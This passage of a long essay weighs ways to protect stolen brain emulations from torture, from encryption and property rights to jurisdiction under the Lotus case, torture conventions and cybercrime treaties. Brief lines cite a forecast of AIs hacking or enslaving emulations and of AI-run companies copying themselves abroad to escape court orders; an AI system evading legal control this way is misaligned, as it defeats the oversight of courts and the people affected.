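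Inspection would miss some machines too. Someone careful enough to escape a determined police force might also hide his computer from inspectors, so the fair comparison is between the victims each approach would fail to protect. Inspection would do better against abusers who have not hidden their machines and whom nobody has reported, like the employee in the solitary case. To justify the intrusion, supporters of inspection would have to show that such people do a large part of the harm.

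The police can also focus on the supply of scans, since nobody can run Anna without a copy of her. If they treated every theft of a scan from a clinic as seriously as a kidnapping, they might recover the file before it spread. This would no longer work once the file was public.

Finally, a defender can say that arresting the 99 frees 99 people, whose rescue is worth just as much to them whatever happens on the machine the police never found. But a government can't judge from these arrests whether it is doing enough. If arrests fell from one year to the next, the police could not tell whether fewer people were abusing emulations or the abusers had become better at hiding.

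## The case for locks, ownership and the right to leave

Inspectors and police may reach a digital person too late. Supporters of a third view would give digital persons the means to protect themselves, so that fewer need rescuing.

In a passage that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg says that emulations should have strict privacy and should own the hardware they run on, or at least have legal protection for it, "since it is in a sense their physical bodies". Engineers might help by encrypting the simulation, so that the machine's operator cannot read the mind running on it, and by building tamper-resistant hardware.

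A host who owns the computer a digital person runs on can slow her down until she loses touch with everyone outside. A Gizmodo article on Sandberg's concerns raises the question of whether an emulation has a right to run in real time, and a digital person who owned her computer could set her own speed. But ownership does little about theft. The employee who copied Anna runs her on his own computer, and a law that made that computer hers would help only after somebody had found it.

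Many digital persons may also be too poor to own anything. Hanson forecasts that once about a thousand people have been scanned and their copies compete for work, almost all wages will fall to no more than four times the cost of renting hardware and utilities. Most emulations would then keep renting the hardware they run on, and their safety would depend on its owners and on their own locks.

### Whether the locks would hold

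Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that brain emulation would be comparatively safe if people can enforce property rights in processor time (the use of a computer's chips), and more likely to destabilise world politics if processor time is easy to steal. Secure processor time also matters to Anna, because a thief needs a computer to run her file. If he can hijack other people's computers, he can run her without paying for hosting or opening an account in his name, and a digital person who owns her hardware can suddenly lose control of it.

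Eckersley and Sandberg give similar advice about publishing the technology. If the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, openness makes emulation safer, but if they are deeply and unavoidably insecure, openness may make it more dangerous. They tentatively believe the computers can be secured, and recommend open research and open-source software.

Others are less hopeful. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists an overall advantage for attackers among the features of cyber conflict, though it also notes that people built cyberspace and can adapt it. In *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion on a science-fiction project's forum, one contributor expects capable AIs to arrive before emulations and to be able to hack or enslave them relatively easily.

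The more attacks there are, the more likely it is that one will succeed. Suppose a clinic protects its scans with *k* independent defences, and an attack has a probability *p* of getting past each one. The probability that at least one of *n* attacks gets past all of them is 1 − (1 − *p*^*k*)^*n*. If each defence stops nine attacks in ten, a thousand attacks have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success against three defences. A fourth defence cuts this to about 10 per cent, but ten thousand attacks raise it to 63 per cent again. Defenders can offset a rise in attacks by adding defences, provided the defences are independent. A dishonest administrator with all the passwords can get past all of them at once. A single breach may be enough to lose control of a scan permanently, since nobody can be sure of recovering every copy a thief has made.

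### Power over someone who cannot leave

Chomanski doubts that laws and locks are enough, because somebody has to make and enforce them. He starts with the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability. One person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, she can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. Chomanski calls this extreme vulnerability and treats each condition as a matter of degree. Someone is less vulnerable if more people could supply what she needs, if she needs it less, or if the supplier is less free to refuse. Having more suppliers helps only if they are independent, so ten hosts who act together leave Anna no safer than one.

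Chomanski then imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, into a child with good prospects. But the child will carry an indestructible device that only a man named Balthasar can use to alter the child's mood, intelligence and personality, or to kill the child. Chomanski thinks the genie may make this offer to Balthasar, and Balthasar may accept it, if everyone always does what justice requires. In a world of selfish people who enjoy cruelty, both would act wrongly, and no institution could help because its staff would be as cruel as everyone else.

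The real world lies between the two, with a few saints, a few sadists and a majority who are mainly self-interested. Chomanski infers that the ethics of creating an emulation depends largely on what other people will do with their power over it. Protecting emulations also depends on how officials will use their power, so an institution that works only if its officials are better than the people they supervise does not solve the problem.

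He tests three familiar institutions against this standard:

- **Licences.** Creators of emulations might need a licence, as the philosopher Hugh LaFollette once proposed for parents. Chomanski borrows a reply from Christopher Freiman, who argues that politics often shapes such rules more than evidence does. If the right to create emulations brought money or prestige, interest groups would try to control who received it.
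- **Monitoring.** An agency could watch over emulations as child protection services watch over children. Chomanski cites studies that found no effect of mandatory reporting and investigations on children's wellbeing. He adds that most parents are attached to their children, while the creator of an emulation may feel nothing for it.
- **Ethics boards.** Committees that review experiments on people could review emulation research too. Some scholars are very critical of these boards, and others complain that nobody has workable criteria for judging how well they do.

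This evidence is too thin to support the conclusion. Even if investigated children do no better, the prospect of an investigation may restrain other parents, and a study could miss that effect. The lack of good measures of ethics boards is not evidence for or against them. That leaves the general point about self-interest, which Chomanski also raises against Sandberg's safeguards, since ordinary people would have to enforce those too. This is a good objection to relying on property law alone, but it has less force against encryption, which, once properly installed, keeps working whether or not any official cares about Anna.

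### Competing protectors

Chomanski would instead let emulations choose their protectors. He assumes that they can work for money and would spend some of it on security. Firms would compete for their business, and a badly treated client could switch. Firms would also have a reason to look for abuse, because every neglected emulation is a potential customer. Alternatively, emulations could choose their citizenship, and governments would compete to protect them in return for taxes.

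He responds to the worry about secret laboratories by arguing that secrecy would hamper any other system too, and that agencies competing for clients would have an incentive to find hidden runs. But an agency that looked for them by monitoring strangers' energy use would be carrying out the kind of surveillance that people object to from governments.

The right to leave is also useless to a digital person who cannot say that she wants to leave. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests minimum design standards for sentient digital minds, under which they should be able to express their interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and express a wish to leave their circumstances. It also suggests a possible ban on simulating living people without their consent. The design standards would make it harder for a host to build a digital person who never complains,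 but someone outside the host's control would still have to hear her complaints.

Low wages are another difficulty, because an emulation that earns little more than its running costs cannot pay much for protection. Hanson expects all the copies of one person to form a clan, whose members share finances and legal liability and trust each other more than family members do now. This would partly solve the problem, because a clan could insure all its members together and would have a strong motive to search for any who were stolen.

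### Minds that a captor cannot copy or coerce

A more ambitious approach is to build the protection into the digital person. Engineers could load a mind onto a chip and then blow a fuse so that outsiders could no longer write to its memory. The person's own mental processes could still change the memory, so she could keep learning. The chip would also have to stop outsiders from reading the memory, because otherwise they could copy her onto a computer without the fuse.

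Software could offer a similar defence. A digital person would live in an encrypted virtual home and decide what to see, whom to hear and when to pause. A captor who tampered with the encrypted file would get only noise. He could cut her off, stop her or delete her, but he could not hurt her directly. The strongest known method would slow her roughly ten billion times, so one second of her life would take more than 300 years. Combinations of methods that need less computation might eventually make the slowdown tolerable.

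These protections help mainly by removing the motive for theft. A thief who can't make Anna work or scream has little reason to pay for her electricity. If he runs her anyway, she is in solitary confinement in her own home, but she can escape it by pausing herself.

A patient captor could still save her state, try to persuade her to let him in, and restore her each time she refused. He would need to succeed only once. To prevent this, she could decline to run unless a tamper-resistant device had numbered and signed each new input, so that nobody could put her through the same moment twice. But restoring a backup also returns her to an earlier moment, so if the captor deleted her, her own lock would stop her friends from running any backup they held. She could let trusted people override the lock, but a thief could then threaten them to get access.

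Anna would also find it hard to know that the lock works. In 1993 Witham, in *Verifying Privacy as an Upload/AI?*, asked a mailing list of cryptography enthusiasts how a program could verify that it had privacy. He found the question tough even when he assumed strong encryption, tamper-proof computers and proven barriers between programs. One partial answer uses a public ledger, a shared record that is hard to forge. Anna could refuse to run unless she could post messages there and see other entries follow them. Her posts would show her roughly how fast she was running and reveal copies whose lives had diverged from hers. She could not count exact copies, because they would post identical messages.

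A digital person might also bargain with its operator. The fictional *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015) describes a mind that publishes the terms on which any copy of it will cooperate. It requires freedom from torture, contact with outsiders, and either a reasonable chance to pay off the cost of having been started or release from the debt. An operator who wants good work has a reason to accept these terms, but one who wants to cause pain does not. An operator who can edit the mind may instead remove its attachment to the terms.

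### Guarding the scan, or never making it

All these defences have to be in place before the theft. If the employee steals an unprotected scan of Anna, he can start her without a home, a fused chip or a ledger, and any locks she acquires later will protect only her later self. Her protection therefore depends on whether the clinic can keep the scan from being stolen.

The size of the data makes it a little harder to steal. The raw images, at two billion terabytes or more, would take about 50,000 years to send over a connection of ten gigabits per second. The finished model would be much smaller. If it needed ten bytes for each of roughly 100 trillion synapses, it would fill 1,000 terabytes and take nine days to send over the same connection. A clinic could stretch this to 25 years by limiting its outgoing connection to ten megabits per second, but an insider could still carry the model out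 on a few dozen large hard disks.

The clinic could also encrypt the scan and divide the key among Anna, itself and a notary, so that it took any two of them to open the file. The employee would then have stolen an unreadable file. The file would be most vulnerable when two of them combined their parts of the key to start her, because the computer running her would need either a readable copy or a computationally intensive method of working on encrypted data.

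The only complete protection is never to make the scan. Some people argue that because a stored mind can last indefinitely, someone cruel will almost certainly get hold of it eventually. That follows only if the risk doesn't fall fast enough. If the risk of theft stays at one in a thousand each year, the chance that the mind has been stolen passes one half after about 700 years. If the yearly risk starts at that level but halves every century, the total chance of theft never reaches 20 per cent. Not every theft would end in torture, either. Someone who fears even a small chance of torture has a good reason to refuse a scan, but that doesn't give her the right to decide for others.

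### Captives, havens and locked doors

Competition protects only customers, so it doesn't help Anna's stolen copy. The copy has no income and no way to contact an agency, and she can't move to a better country because the employee decides where her file goes.

Chomanski's paper contains the beginnings of two replies. If emulation preserves personal identity, he says, people could hire an agency before the procedure. Anna could have signed such a contract at the clinic and paid for a search for unauthorised copies that continued after her death. For emulated animals, which cannot sign contracts, he would let outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. The same rule could cover human captives. He admits that people who profit from these lawsuits would profit from abuse, and suggests that companies insuring the creators of emulations might help limit this.

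Under both replies, somebody would pay for a search, but the searcher would have no right to enter a house. An agency that traced Anna to the employee's spare room would still have to call the police. So in the solitary case, self-protection helps mainly by making the stolen file useless. If that fails, Anna again depends on tips and warrants.

Choice among countries could also lead governments to compete for people who abuse emulations, as well as for well-treated emulations. Chomanski raises the possibility of a "race to the bottom", in which jurisdictions narrow their definition of abuse to attract research, and says he is not sure how to solve it. *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes a similar warning about companies run by AI. Such a company could copy itself into a new jurisdiction and dissolve the original, and founding a new one can take as little as an hour and seventy dollars. If copies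 exist in three countries, a court order against one has no effect on the others.

The same ease of movement could save a digital person who controls her own file by letting her flee a bad host in minutes. Defenders of the right to leave can also argue that havens for abuse would exist whether or not emulations could choose their citizenship, and that other countries could pressure those havens. This is a reasonable argument, but it means that the people the freedom to leave helps most are already fairly free.

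Locks have a similar weakness, because a thief can use the same kind of encryption that protects Anna to keep the police out. A resident could even hold captives inside her encrypted home.

The law could require hosts to let each resident send regular signed messages to an outside body, and treat silence as grounds for a search. That would protect people the authorities know about, but not Anna, whom the employee would never register. A better reply is that locks may prevent more captures than they conceal. That depends on how many people have locks before a thief reaches them, and on how many unprotected scans already circulate, since even one could supply every abuser who wanted a victim.

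### Where the three views disagree

Supporters of inspection, police work and self-protection can all agree that Anna deserves protection. Much of their disagreement comes down to these questions of fact:

| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Can attackers usually defeat good computer security? | Locks and guarded scans will fail too often to rely on | Self-protection can prevent most thefts |
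| Do hidden, unreported offenders do much of the harm? | Police who wait for tips will miss many victims | Routine inspection adds little |
| Will states prosecute abuse on foreign servers and help each other with evidence and arrests? | Police work can reach businesses abroad | Victims abroad depend on their own defences |
| Can police find a server that conceals its address? | Hiding a business gives it limited protection | Police need an informer, a payment trail or a mistake |
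| Does a running emulation leave a recognisable pattern of computing or power use? | Inspectors can narrow their search without opening every machine | They must look inside or wait for a report |
| Can software recognise a stolen copy of a particular person? | Hosts can search for known victims | Only a closer examination will identify them |
| Can encryption keep an inspector out? | Universal inspection fails, and locks protect captives and captors alike | Digital persons cannot count on privacy |
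| Can an inspector detect abuse without exposing or endangering everyone else? | The main objection to inspection weakens | Inspection may do more harm than it prevents |
| Can other countries make a haven change its conduct? | Police work and free choice of citizenship both become safer | Abusers can move to the most lenient country |

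## May a state prosecute abuse committed on a foreign server?

In the commercial case, the server is in a country where running Anna is legal. Germany might want to pass a law that covers conduct abroad and try people who break it, or send officers into the foreign data centre to seize the machine. International law lets states legislate about conduct abroad fairly freely, but it hardly ever lets them enforce their laws there.

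### The *Lotus* judgment

The leading case on this difference began in 1926, when a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight people from the Turkish ship died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, and a court convicted him of manslaughter. France and Turkey took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. France argued that Turkey needed a rule permitting the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it.

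In the 1927 judgment, which WorldCourts reproduces, the judges sided with Turkey. They held that states have "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws to acts abroad, but that no state may exercise its power "in any form in the territory of another State" unless a custom or treaty allows it. For example, they said the captain of a warship near a collision would break international law merely by sending an officer aboard the foreign vessel to take evidence. Turkey avoided the problem by arresting Demons in a Turkish port.

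A German judge could therefore issue a warrant for whoever runs Anna abroad, but German officers could not arrest him there or copy his disks without the host state's consent. States disagree about whether an officer who logs into the server from Berlin is acting abroad.

A state's freedom to legislate for conduct abroad is less secure than the ban on acting there. The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case. *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder* argues that no criminal law can bind anyone outside the national territory, though it discusses an exception for foreigners who attack the state's own safety or credit. Most international lawyers now take a view closer to the French position, that a state needs a recognised ground for prosecuting conduct abroad, so Germany should be able to name one.

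### Six grounds for prosecution

| Ground | A state may prosecute if | In the commercial case |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Part of the crime took place on its soil | Covers the copying at the clinic, and whatever the employee or a customer does from Germany |
| Effects | Someone acted elsewhere, but the results occurred on its soil | Doubtful, because Anna suffers in the host country |
| Offender's nationality | The offender is its citizen or, under some laws, its resident | Covers German operators and customers anywhere |
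| Victim's nationality | The victim is its citizen | Depends on whether Anna's copy is German |
| Protection of the state | The crime threatens the state's own security or credit | Rarely applies |
| Universality | The crime is one that every state may try | Applies only if states add this crime to the list |

The employee is easy to prosecute because he stole the scan in Germany. Prosecution is harder if he sells the file to a foreigner who has never been to Germany and runs it abroad for foreign customers. The purchase may link the buyer to Germany, but the torture happens entirely abroad.

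Germany might then claim jurisdiction because the abuse had effects in Germany. The *Lotus* judges observed that many countries treat a crime as committed at home if one of its elements, especially its effects, occurred there. In 2000 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this idea broadly. It held that German law covered Holocaust denial that an Australian had published on an Australian website, because people in Germany could read it and it could disturb the peace there. German courts have since been more cautious. Under the 2000 ruling's reasoning, Germany could prosecute a foreign host who streamed Anna's torment to viewers in Germany. But the host could avoid prosecution on that basis by blocking those viewers, which would leave Anna no better off.

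The protective ground normally covers crimes such as counterfeiting a state's currency or spying on it, not torturing a private citizen. However, a stolen scan of Germany's defence minister would contain state secrets, and a captor could interrogate the copy as often as he liked. Germany would then have a strong claim to prosecute the captor wherever he was.

### Distributed runs and the nationality of a copy

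An operator might try to avoid every country's law by splitting a run between countries. Suppose data centres in five countries each simulate a fifth of Anna's neurons and exchange signals. No court has had to decide where such a person is. But if a crime counts as committed wherever one element of it occurs, as in the practice the *Lotus* judges described, all five countries could claim that the crime took place on their soil. Splitting the run would therefore increase the number of states able to prosecute, if some of them had banned the abuse.

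If the ban forbade only "running a person", five operators who shared a run could each argue that their own machines ran only part of one. Legislators could close this gap by making it a crime to contribute knowingly to an unauthorised run. The word "knowingly" would protect a company that had rented out its machines without knowing what they were for.

Anna's nationality is a harder question because nationality law assumes that people are born. If the copy is legally the same person as Anna, she is German, and so is every other copy. If she is a new person, she has no parents to inherit a nationality from, and her only birthplace is a server. She might be stateless, or she might be a national of the country that hosts the server and tolerates her abuse.

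Germany could declare that any copy of a German counts as German for this offence, but other states might not accept that. In the *Nottebohm* case of 1955, the International Court of Justice held that Guatemala did not have to recognise the citizenship that Liechtenstein had given to a man with hardly any connection to Liechtenstein. Anna's copy has a better claim, since she remembers a life in Germany and may have family there. But *Nottebohm* concerned a state's right to bring claims on a citizen's behalf, so it is only a rough guide. The *Lotus* judges declined to decide whether the victim's nationality alone justifies a prosecution.

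### Torture and universal jurisdiction

If torturing a digital person became a crime of universal jurisdiction, a state could prosecute it without any of these links. Any state that catches pirates has long been able to try them, and the 1984 United Nations Convention against Torture created a similar rule for torturers. A member state that finds a suspect on its territory must investigate and, where the circumstances justify it, detain him. It must then either extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors. This duty applies wherever the torture took place and whatever the victim's nationality.

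Britain had to apply these rules in October 1998, when police in London arrested Chile's former ruler, Augusto Pinochet, on a Spanish warrant. The following year the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that he had no immunity from charges of torture under the Convention. But it excluded most of the charges, because torture abroad had become a crime in British law only in September 1988, after most of the alleged acts. In March 2000 the home secretary let Pinochet return to Chile on grounds of ill health, and he died in 2006 without a conviction.

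Hissène Habré, president of Chad from 1982 to 1990, moved to Senegal after losing power. According to the International Crimes Database's *Belgium v. Senegal*, Belgium issued a warrant for him in 2005, but an appeal court in Dakar held that he had immunity. Senegal referred the matter to the African Union and reformed its laws, but said it could not afford a trial. Donors eventually pledged $8.6 million. Belgium sued Senegal in 2009. The International Court of Justice, in *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite* (2012), ordered Senegal to submit the case for prosecution "without further delay" if it did not extradite him. A special court in Dakar convicted Habré in 2016, 16 years after victims first filed complaints there.

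The third case, against Anwar Raslan, was quicker. Raslan, a colonel in Syrian intelligence, deserted in 2012. He obtained asylum in Germany, and police there arrested him in 2019, according to JURIST's *German court finds former Syrian colonel guilty of crimes against humanity* (2022). His trial in Koblenz concerned a Damascus prison he had overseen in 2011 and 2012 and lasted from April 2020 to January 2022, according to Michigan Public (2022). Qantara's *Germany convicts Syrian ex-colonel in 'historic' torture trial* reports that more than 80 witnesses testified and that the judges sentenced him to life in prison for crimes including 27 murders and the torture of 4,000 people.

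All three suspects had travelled to, or settled in, a country that could arrest them. German courts generally do not try absent defendants, so an operator who stays in a friendly country is unlikely to be tried in Germany. He would still risk arrest whenever he travelled, which is a serious burden for someone with customers and bank accounts abroad but a small one for someone who works alone.

Much depended on political will. The Irish Times' *Former Syrian colonel handed life sentence over torture prison role* attributes the German trials partly to China and Russia blocking international tribunals for Syria. German prosecutors did not need those countries' agreement. By contrast, Belgium repealed its broad universal jurisdiction law in 2003, after the United States threatened to stop paying for NATO's new headquarters in Brussels.

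Some of the delay would not recur in Anna's case, because a man who rents out a stolen scan cannot claim the immunity of a former head of state, as Pinochet and Habré could. But the Koblenz court had survivors who had escaped and could describe what had happened to them. Anna's prosecutors may have no victim who can testify if the operator still has the only copy of her or has reset her after each session.

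### Why a private torturer falls outside the Convention

The Convention would probably not cover Anna's captor anyway. It defines torture as severe physical or mental pain or suffering that someone intentionally inflicts on a person for purposes such as punishment or intimidation, and it requires that a public official inflict the pain, instigate it, consent to it or acquiesce in it. An employee who torments Anna for money or pleasure is not acting for any state.

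In the commercial case, a prosecutor could argue that officials in the host country "acquiesced" in torture if they knew about the business and did nothing. The operator might then come within the definition. The host could reply that its officials had no duty to stop something that its law allowed. The prosecutor could not argue acquiescence in the solitary case, because no official knows about the run. In both cases, the prosecutor would also have to persuade a court that Anna's copy is a "person".

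Germany convicted Raslan of a different offence, crimes against humanity, which its courts may try without any link to Germany. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, torture as a crime against humanity does not require the involvement of an official, but it must be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, carried out under the policy of a state or an organisation. A company that stole and tormented thousands of people might conceivably meet this test, but a man who held one captive would not.

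### Laws against abusing children abroad

Laws on the sexual abuse of children abroad are a better model for Anna's case because they apply to private offenders. The United States can imprison its citizens and permanent residents for up to 30 years for such abuse, even if the act was legal where it took place, according to the Department of Justice's *Citizen's Guide To U.S. Federal Law On The Extraterritorial Sexual Exploitation*. Germany also prosecutes Germans for sexually abusing children abroad, whatever the local law. The Council of Europe's 2007 convention on child sexual abuse requires its parties to do the same for the most serious of these offences.

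American prosecutors have used their law only modestly. Ropes & Gray (2018), a law firm, counted at least 68 criminal cases for actual or attempted abuse overseas between 2003 and June 2018, or four to five a year. The Department of Justice's *2023 National Strategy for Child Exploitation Prevention & Interdiction Appendices* (2023) lists 184 cases and 70 guilty defendants in the 2021 fiscal year, but those figures cover the whole section of the code, which also punishes taking minors across state lines within the country. Nobody knows how many Americans abuse children abroad, so none of these figures shows what share of offenders is prosecuted.

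Two cases in the Department of Justice's *Extraterritorial Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) show that a successful prosecution depends on custody of the suspect and on people who can give investigators information. Gregory Dow ran an orphanage in Kenya, where he abused girls. He fled home to Pennsylvania in 2017 when the Kenyan authorities found out. Kenyan women living in the United States gave the FBI information, and he received a sentence of more than 15 years. Daniel Johnson ran an orphanage in Cambodia. American officials revoked his passport, and Cambodian police arrested him with the help of a local charity. A Cambodian judge sentenced him to one year, after which the FBI brought him home. He received a life sentence in the United States after agents interviewed more than a dozen people who had lived in the orphanage.

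Johnson's case depended on the host country also regarding his conduct as a crime, and in the commercial case the host country does not. Dow's case is more encouraging, because he returned voluntarily and people outside the institution spoke up. A German who ran Anna abroad might also come home, and a customer or former colleague might report him.

The American law applies to people who travel or live abroad. That suits child abuse better than crimes on a server, because someone can torment Anna on the other side of the world without leaving his flat. If the flat is in Germany, Germany can already prosecute him on the territorial ground. A nationality rule would mainly let it also prosecute Germans who move to the host country to run the business there.

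American law goes further for child sex trafficking by also letting prosecutors charge foreigners who committed the crime abroad, provided the suspect is in the United States. This is a precedent for trying a private crime on the basis of the suspect's presence alone. The law's reach depends on judges as well as Congress. *Prosecuting Sexual Exploitation and Trafficking Abroad* (Beale, 2020) describes a series of Supreme Court decisions that restricted the reach of American law abroad and read federal crimes narrowly.

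### Ships and satellites

An operator could also put his servers on a ship on the high seas, but the ship would still be subject to the state whose flag it flies. The *Lotus* judges compared such a ship to the flag state's own territory. If the flag state has no ban, the ship is as safe for the operator as the foreign data centre.

One exception could help Anna. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982, a warship may board a foreign merchant ship if there are reasonable grounds to suspect it is engaged in the slave trade. An older treaty, from 1926, defines slavery as treating a person as property, which is a fair description of selling access to Anna. But both treaties were written with human bodies in mind, and a flag state could object that a file is not a slave. The right to board also does not clearly include a right to seize the ship or try its crew, as states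 may do with pirates.

The same convention also covers pirate radio stations. Any state where people can receive an unauthorised broadcast from the high seas may prosecute those responsible and board the ship. A treaty on digital persons could give the same powers to every state where customers can buy access to a captive.

Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 gives jurisdiction over a satellite to the state that registered it. Other states have no right to board the satellite on suspicion. The registering state does not need to send anyone up, because it can give orders to the company that controls the satellite from the ground.

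Orbital computing exists, but still on a small scale. The American company Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100 processor in November 2025 and has since trained an AI model on it (Dina, 2026, *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*). The company has booked launches in 2027 for two satellites of eight kilowatts each. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. If Anna's emulation filled 1,000 terabytes, holding it in memory would take 12,500 such processors, which would draw almost nine megawatts. Supplying that power would take more than 40 of the 200-kilowatt satellites that Starcloud plans to build later (Deutscher, 2026, *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit*).

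Much larger systems may follow. On 25 November 2026 the American communications regulator allowed SpaceX to deploy up to a million satellites for a data centre network called Starmind. According to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*, SpaceX has until November 2033 to start deploying them. It must report twice a year how many are in orbit and working, but these reports would not reveal what the satellites run. Google has ordered a launch for its own project (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*), and China also plans data centres in space.

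Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, describes Starmind as a way to avoid the regulatory limits on ground-based data centres. Starmind would not free SpaceX from American jurisdiction if the United States registers the satellites. The greater danger for Anna is a satellite registered by a haven state. But only a state involved in the launch can register a satellite, and if several states are involved, they must agree on which one will. Countries with rockets could refuse to launch computers for a state that has no ban.

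### What the law would have to add

In the solitary case, everything happens in Germany, so the legislature only has to define the offences and recognise an emulation as a possible victim.

In the commercial case, Germany could take several useful steps alone. It could punish anyone in Germany who knowingly contributes to a run, including customers. It could apply the ban to Germans and long-term residents abroad, even where the run is legal, and treat copies of Germans as German victims. It could also let its courts try any suspect who enters the country. A rule that broad might invite politically motivated complaints against foreigners, so prosecutors would need the power to refuse weak cases.

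Other changes would require a treaty. States could copy the Torture Convention's duty to prosecute or extradite but drop the requirement that an official be involved in the crime. The treaty might not cover crimes committed before a state joined it. In the Habré case, the International Court of Justice held that Senegal's duty to prosecute covered only torture committed after it had joined the Convention. This limit would matter less for a captive who is still running, because each further day of an unauthorised run could count as a new offence.

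The country with the servers could decline to join. The members could still try an operator who came within their reach, but their officers would need that country's consent to enter the data centre and stop the run.

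## Can evidence and suspects be obtained from another country?

German police can ask the host country's police to search the foreign data centre for them. States make such requests every day, for bank records, witness statements and, increasingly, computer files. Lawyers call the formal procedure mutual legal assistance.

### One request, stage by stage

Suppose a disgusted customer tells the police in Munich which hosting company is running Anna. A request for help would usually go through six stages:

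1. The prosecutor asks the host country to have the company preserve the data, so that nobody deletes it in the meantime.
2. She writes the full request, which sets out the offence, the facts, the evidence she wants and her reasons for wanting it, and sends it for translation.
3. A central office in Germany checks the request and sends it to its counterpart abroad.
4. The counterpart decides whether its own laws and treaties allow it to help.
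5. A local prosecutor or judge orders the company to hand over the data, or sends police to seize the machine.
6. The evidence travels back through the same two central offices.

Any of these people can send the request back with questions, and local officials deal with their own cases first. In 2014 the committee that oversees the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, found that replies normally took between six months and two years, and that investigators abandoned many requests. The European Commission puts the average at ten months, which would be more than eight years for an emulation running at ten times human speed.

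In the first stage, the company would probably preserve Anna's data by saving a copy of her current state, but the law forbids unauthorised copying. The ban would therefore need an exception for copies that investigators store and never start. The original would meanwhile keep running, so the prosecutor would have to ask for the seizure of the machine as well as its contents.

### An act that only one country punishes

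Anna's request would probably fail at the fourth stage. Many countries help only if the act under investigation is a crime in both states, a condition called dual criminality. Running Anna is legal in the host country, so its officials can refuse.

A case can be blocked completely if the suspect's country has no law against the act, as happened with the Love Bug, a computer worm that infected millions of machines in May 2000. Investigators soon traced it to Onel de Guzman, a young man in Manila, but the Philippines had no law against releasing such a program. Prosecutors there dropped the charges, and the United States could not have him extradited. The Philippines passed a law within weeks, but it did not apply to what he had already done.

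Dual criminality also protects people from unjust prosecution. It lets Germany refuse to help a government prosecute someone for blasphemy. Requiring states to help each other regardless of their own laws would free some captives, but it would also force states to hand over evidence against dissidents.

### Charging the theft instead

The employee has also broken older laws, and a request based on those is more likely to succeed. The Budapest Convention of 2001 and the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, require their members to punish much the same computer crimes. The text of the newer treaty appears in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025).

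Both treaties forbid access to a computer system "without right". The charge fits if the employee broke into a store he had no permission to use, but it may not if he was an administrator who used his own password. Members may also require that the offender got past a security measure, as German law does. American law has a similar gap. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who took money to search a licence-plate database had not exceeded his authorised access, because his job entitled him to use the database.

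Theft is hard to prove because the UN Convention's offence of computer theft or fraud covers only people who cause a loss of property by altering or suppressing data, interfering with a system, or deceiving somebody. The employee did none of these things when he made his copy, and the clinic still has the scan. Unlike the UN Convention, the Budapest Convention requires its members to punish copyright infringement on a commercial scale, which might help if the clinic owns the copyright in the model of Anna's brain.

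A prosecutor could try a more inventive charge, that the operator altered electronic data without right. The UN Convention forbids this and defines electronic data to include programs, and every session with a customer alters Anna's memories. But a host country that sees her as the operator's file will say that he has the right to change it.

The most useful rule may be the one on the proceeds of crime. Members of the UN Convention must, as far as their legal systems allow, punish anyone who knowingly acquires, possesses or uses property that came from one of the listed crimes. The original crime can have taken place abroad, provided it is a crime in both countries. If the copying at the clinic counts as illegal access, and if a court accepts that a copied file is property, then the operator commits an offence in the host country by keeping Anna there, even though running her is legal. The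 rule would also apply to a buyer who had no part in the copying but knew where the file came from. The host country could confiscate the file and the servers.

This route treats Anna as stolen goods. It depends on the employee having obtained her illegally, so it would fail if she had willingly given her scan to a host who later tortured her. The penalties are also those for the lesser crime of illegal access, which carries at most three years in prison in Germany.

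Prosecutors also can't easily start with the theft and add the torture later. The UN Convention forbids Germany to use the evidence in any case not named in its request, unless the host country consents or another treaty between the two states provides otherwise. Extradition has a similar limit, called speciality, which allows a state to try a suspect only for the offences for which he was surrendered. In July 2018 a German court agreed to surrender the Catalan politician Carles Puigdemont to Spain on a charge of misusing public funds, but not for rebellion, because his conduct would not have been an equivalent crime in Germany. Spain withdrew its warrant rather than try him on the lesser charge alone. A host country could likewise surrender Anna's captor only for hacking, which would prevent Germany from trying him for torture.

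### What the Budapest Convention offers

The Budapest Convention has members well beyond Europe, including the United States, Brazil, Nigeria and the Philippines. Papua New Guinea became the 82nd in May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026). More states have brought their criminal laws into line with the convention than have joined it. The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation that drew it up, counts 134 that had done so by December 2025, up from 70 in 2013, though this count does not measure how often they enforce those laws. A definition of crimes against digital persons might spread in the same way, with countries copying it without joining a treaty.

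The treaty's fastest tools are the most useful to an investigator. Each member keeps a contact point open day and night, so the Munich prosecutor could ask for Anna's data to be preserved within hours of hearing about her. Preservation lasts at least 60 days, and members generally may not require dual criminality before ordering it. But they can reserve the right to refuse if they expect that a lack of dual criminality would later prevent them from handing over the data.

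Police may also read data stored in another member country without asking its government, if someone with lawful authority to disclose the data voluntarily agrees. The customer who came forward could open his account for the Munich police and show them his messages and any recordings of his visits. This would prove that the business exists and perhaps that Anna is suffering, but the police still could not look at the rest of the server. Anna might want to permit that, but the host country would regard the operator as the person entitled to do so.

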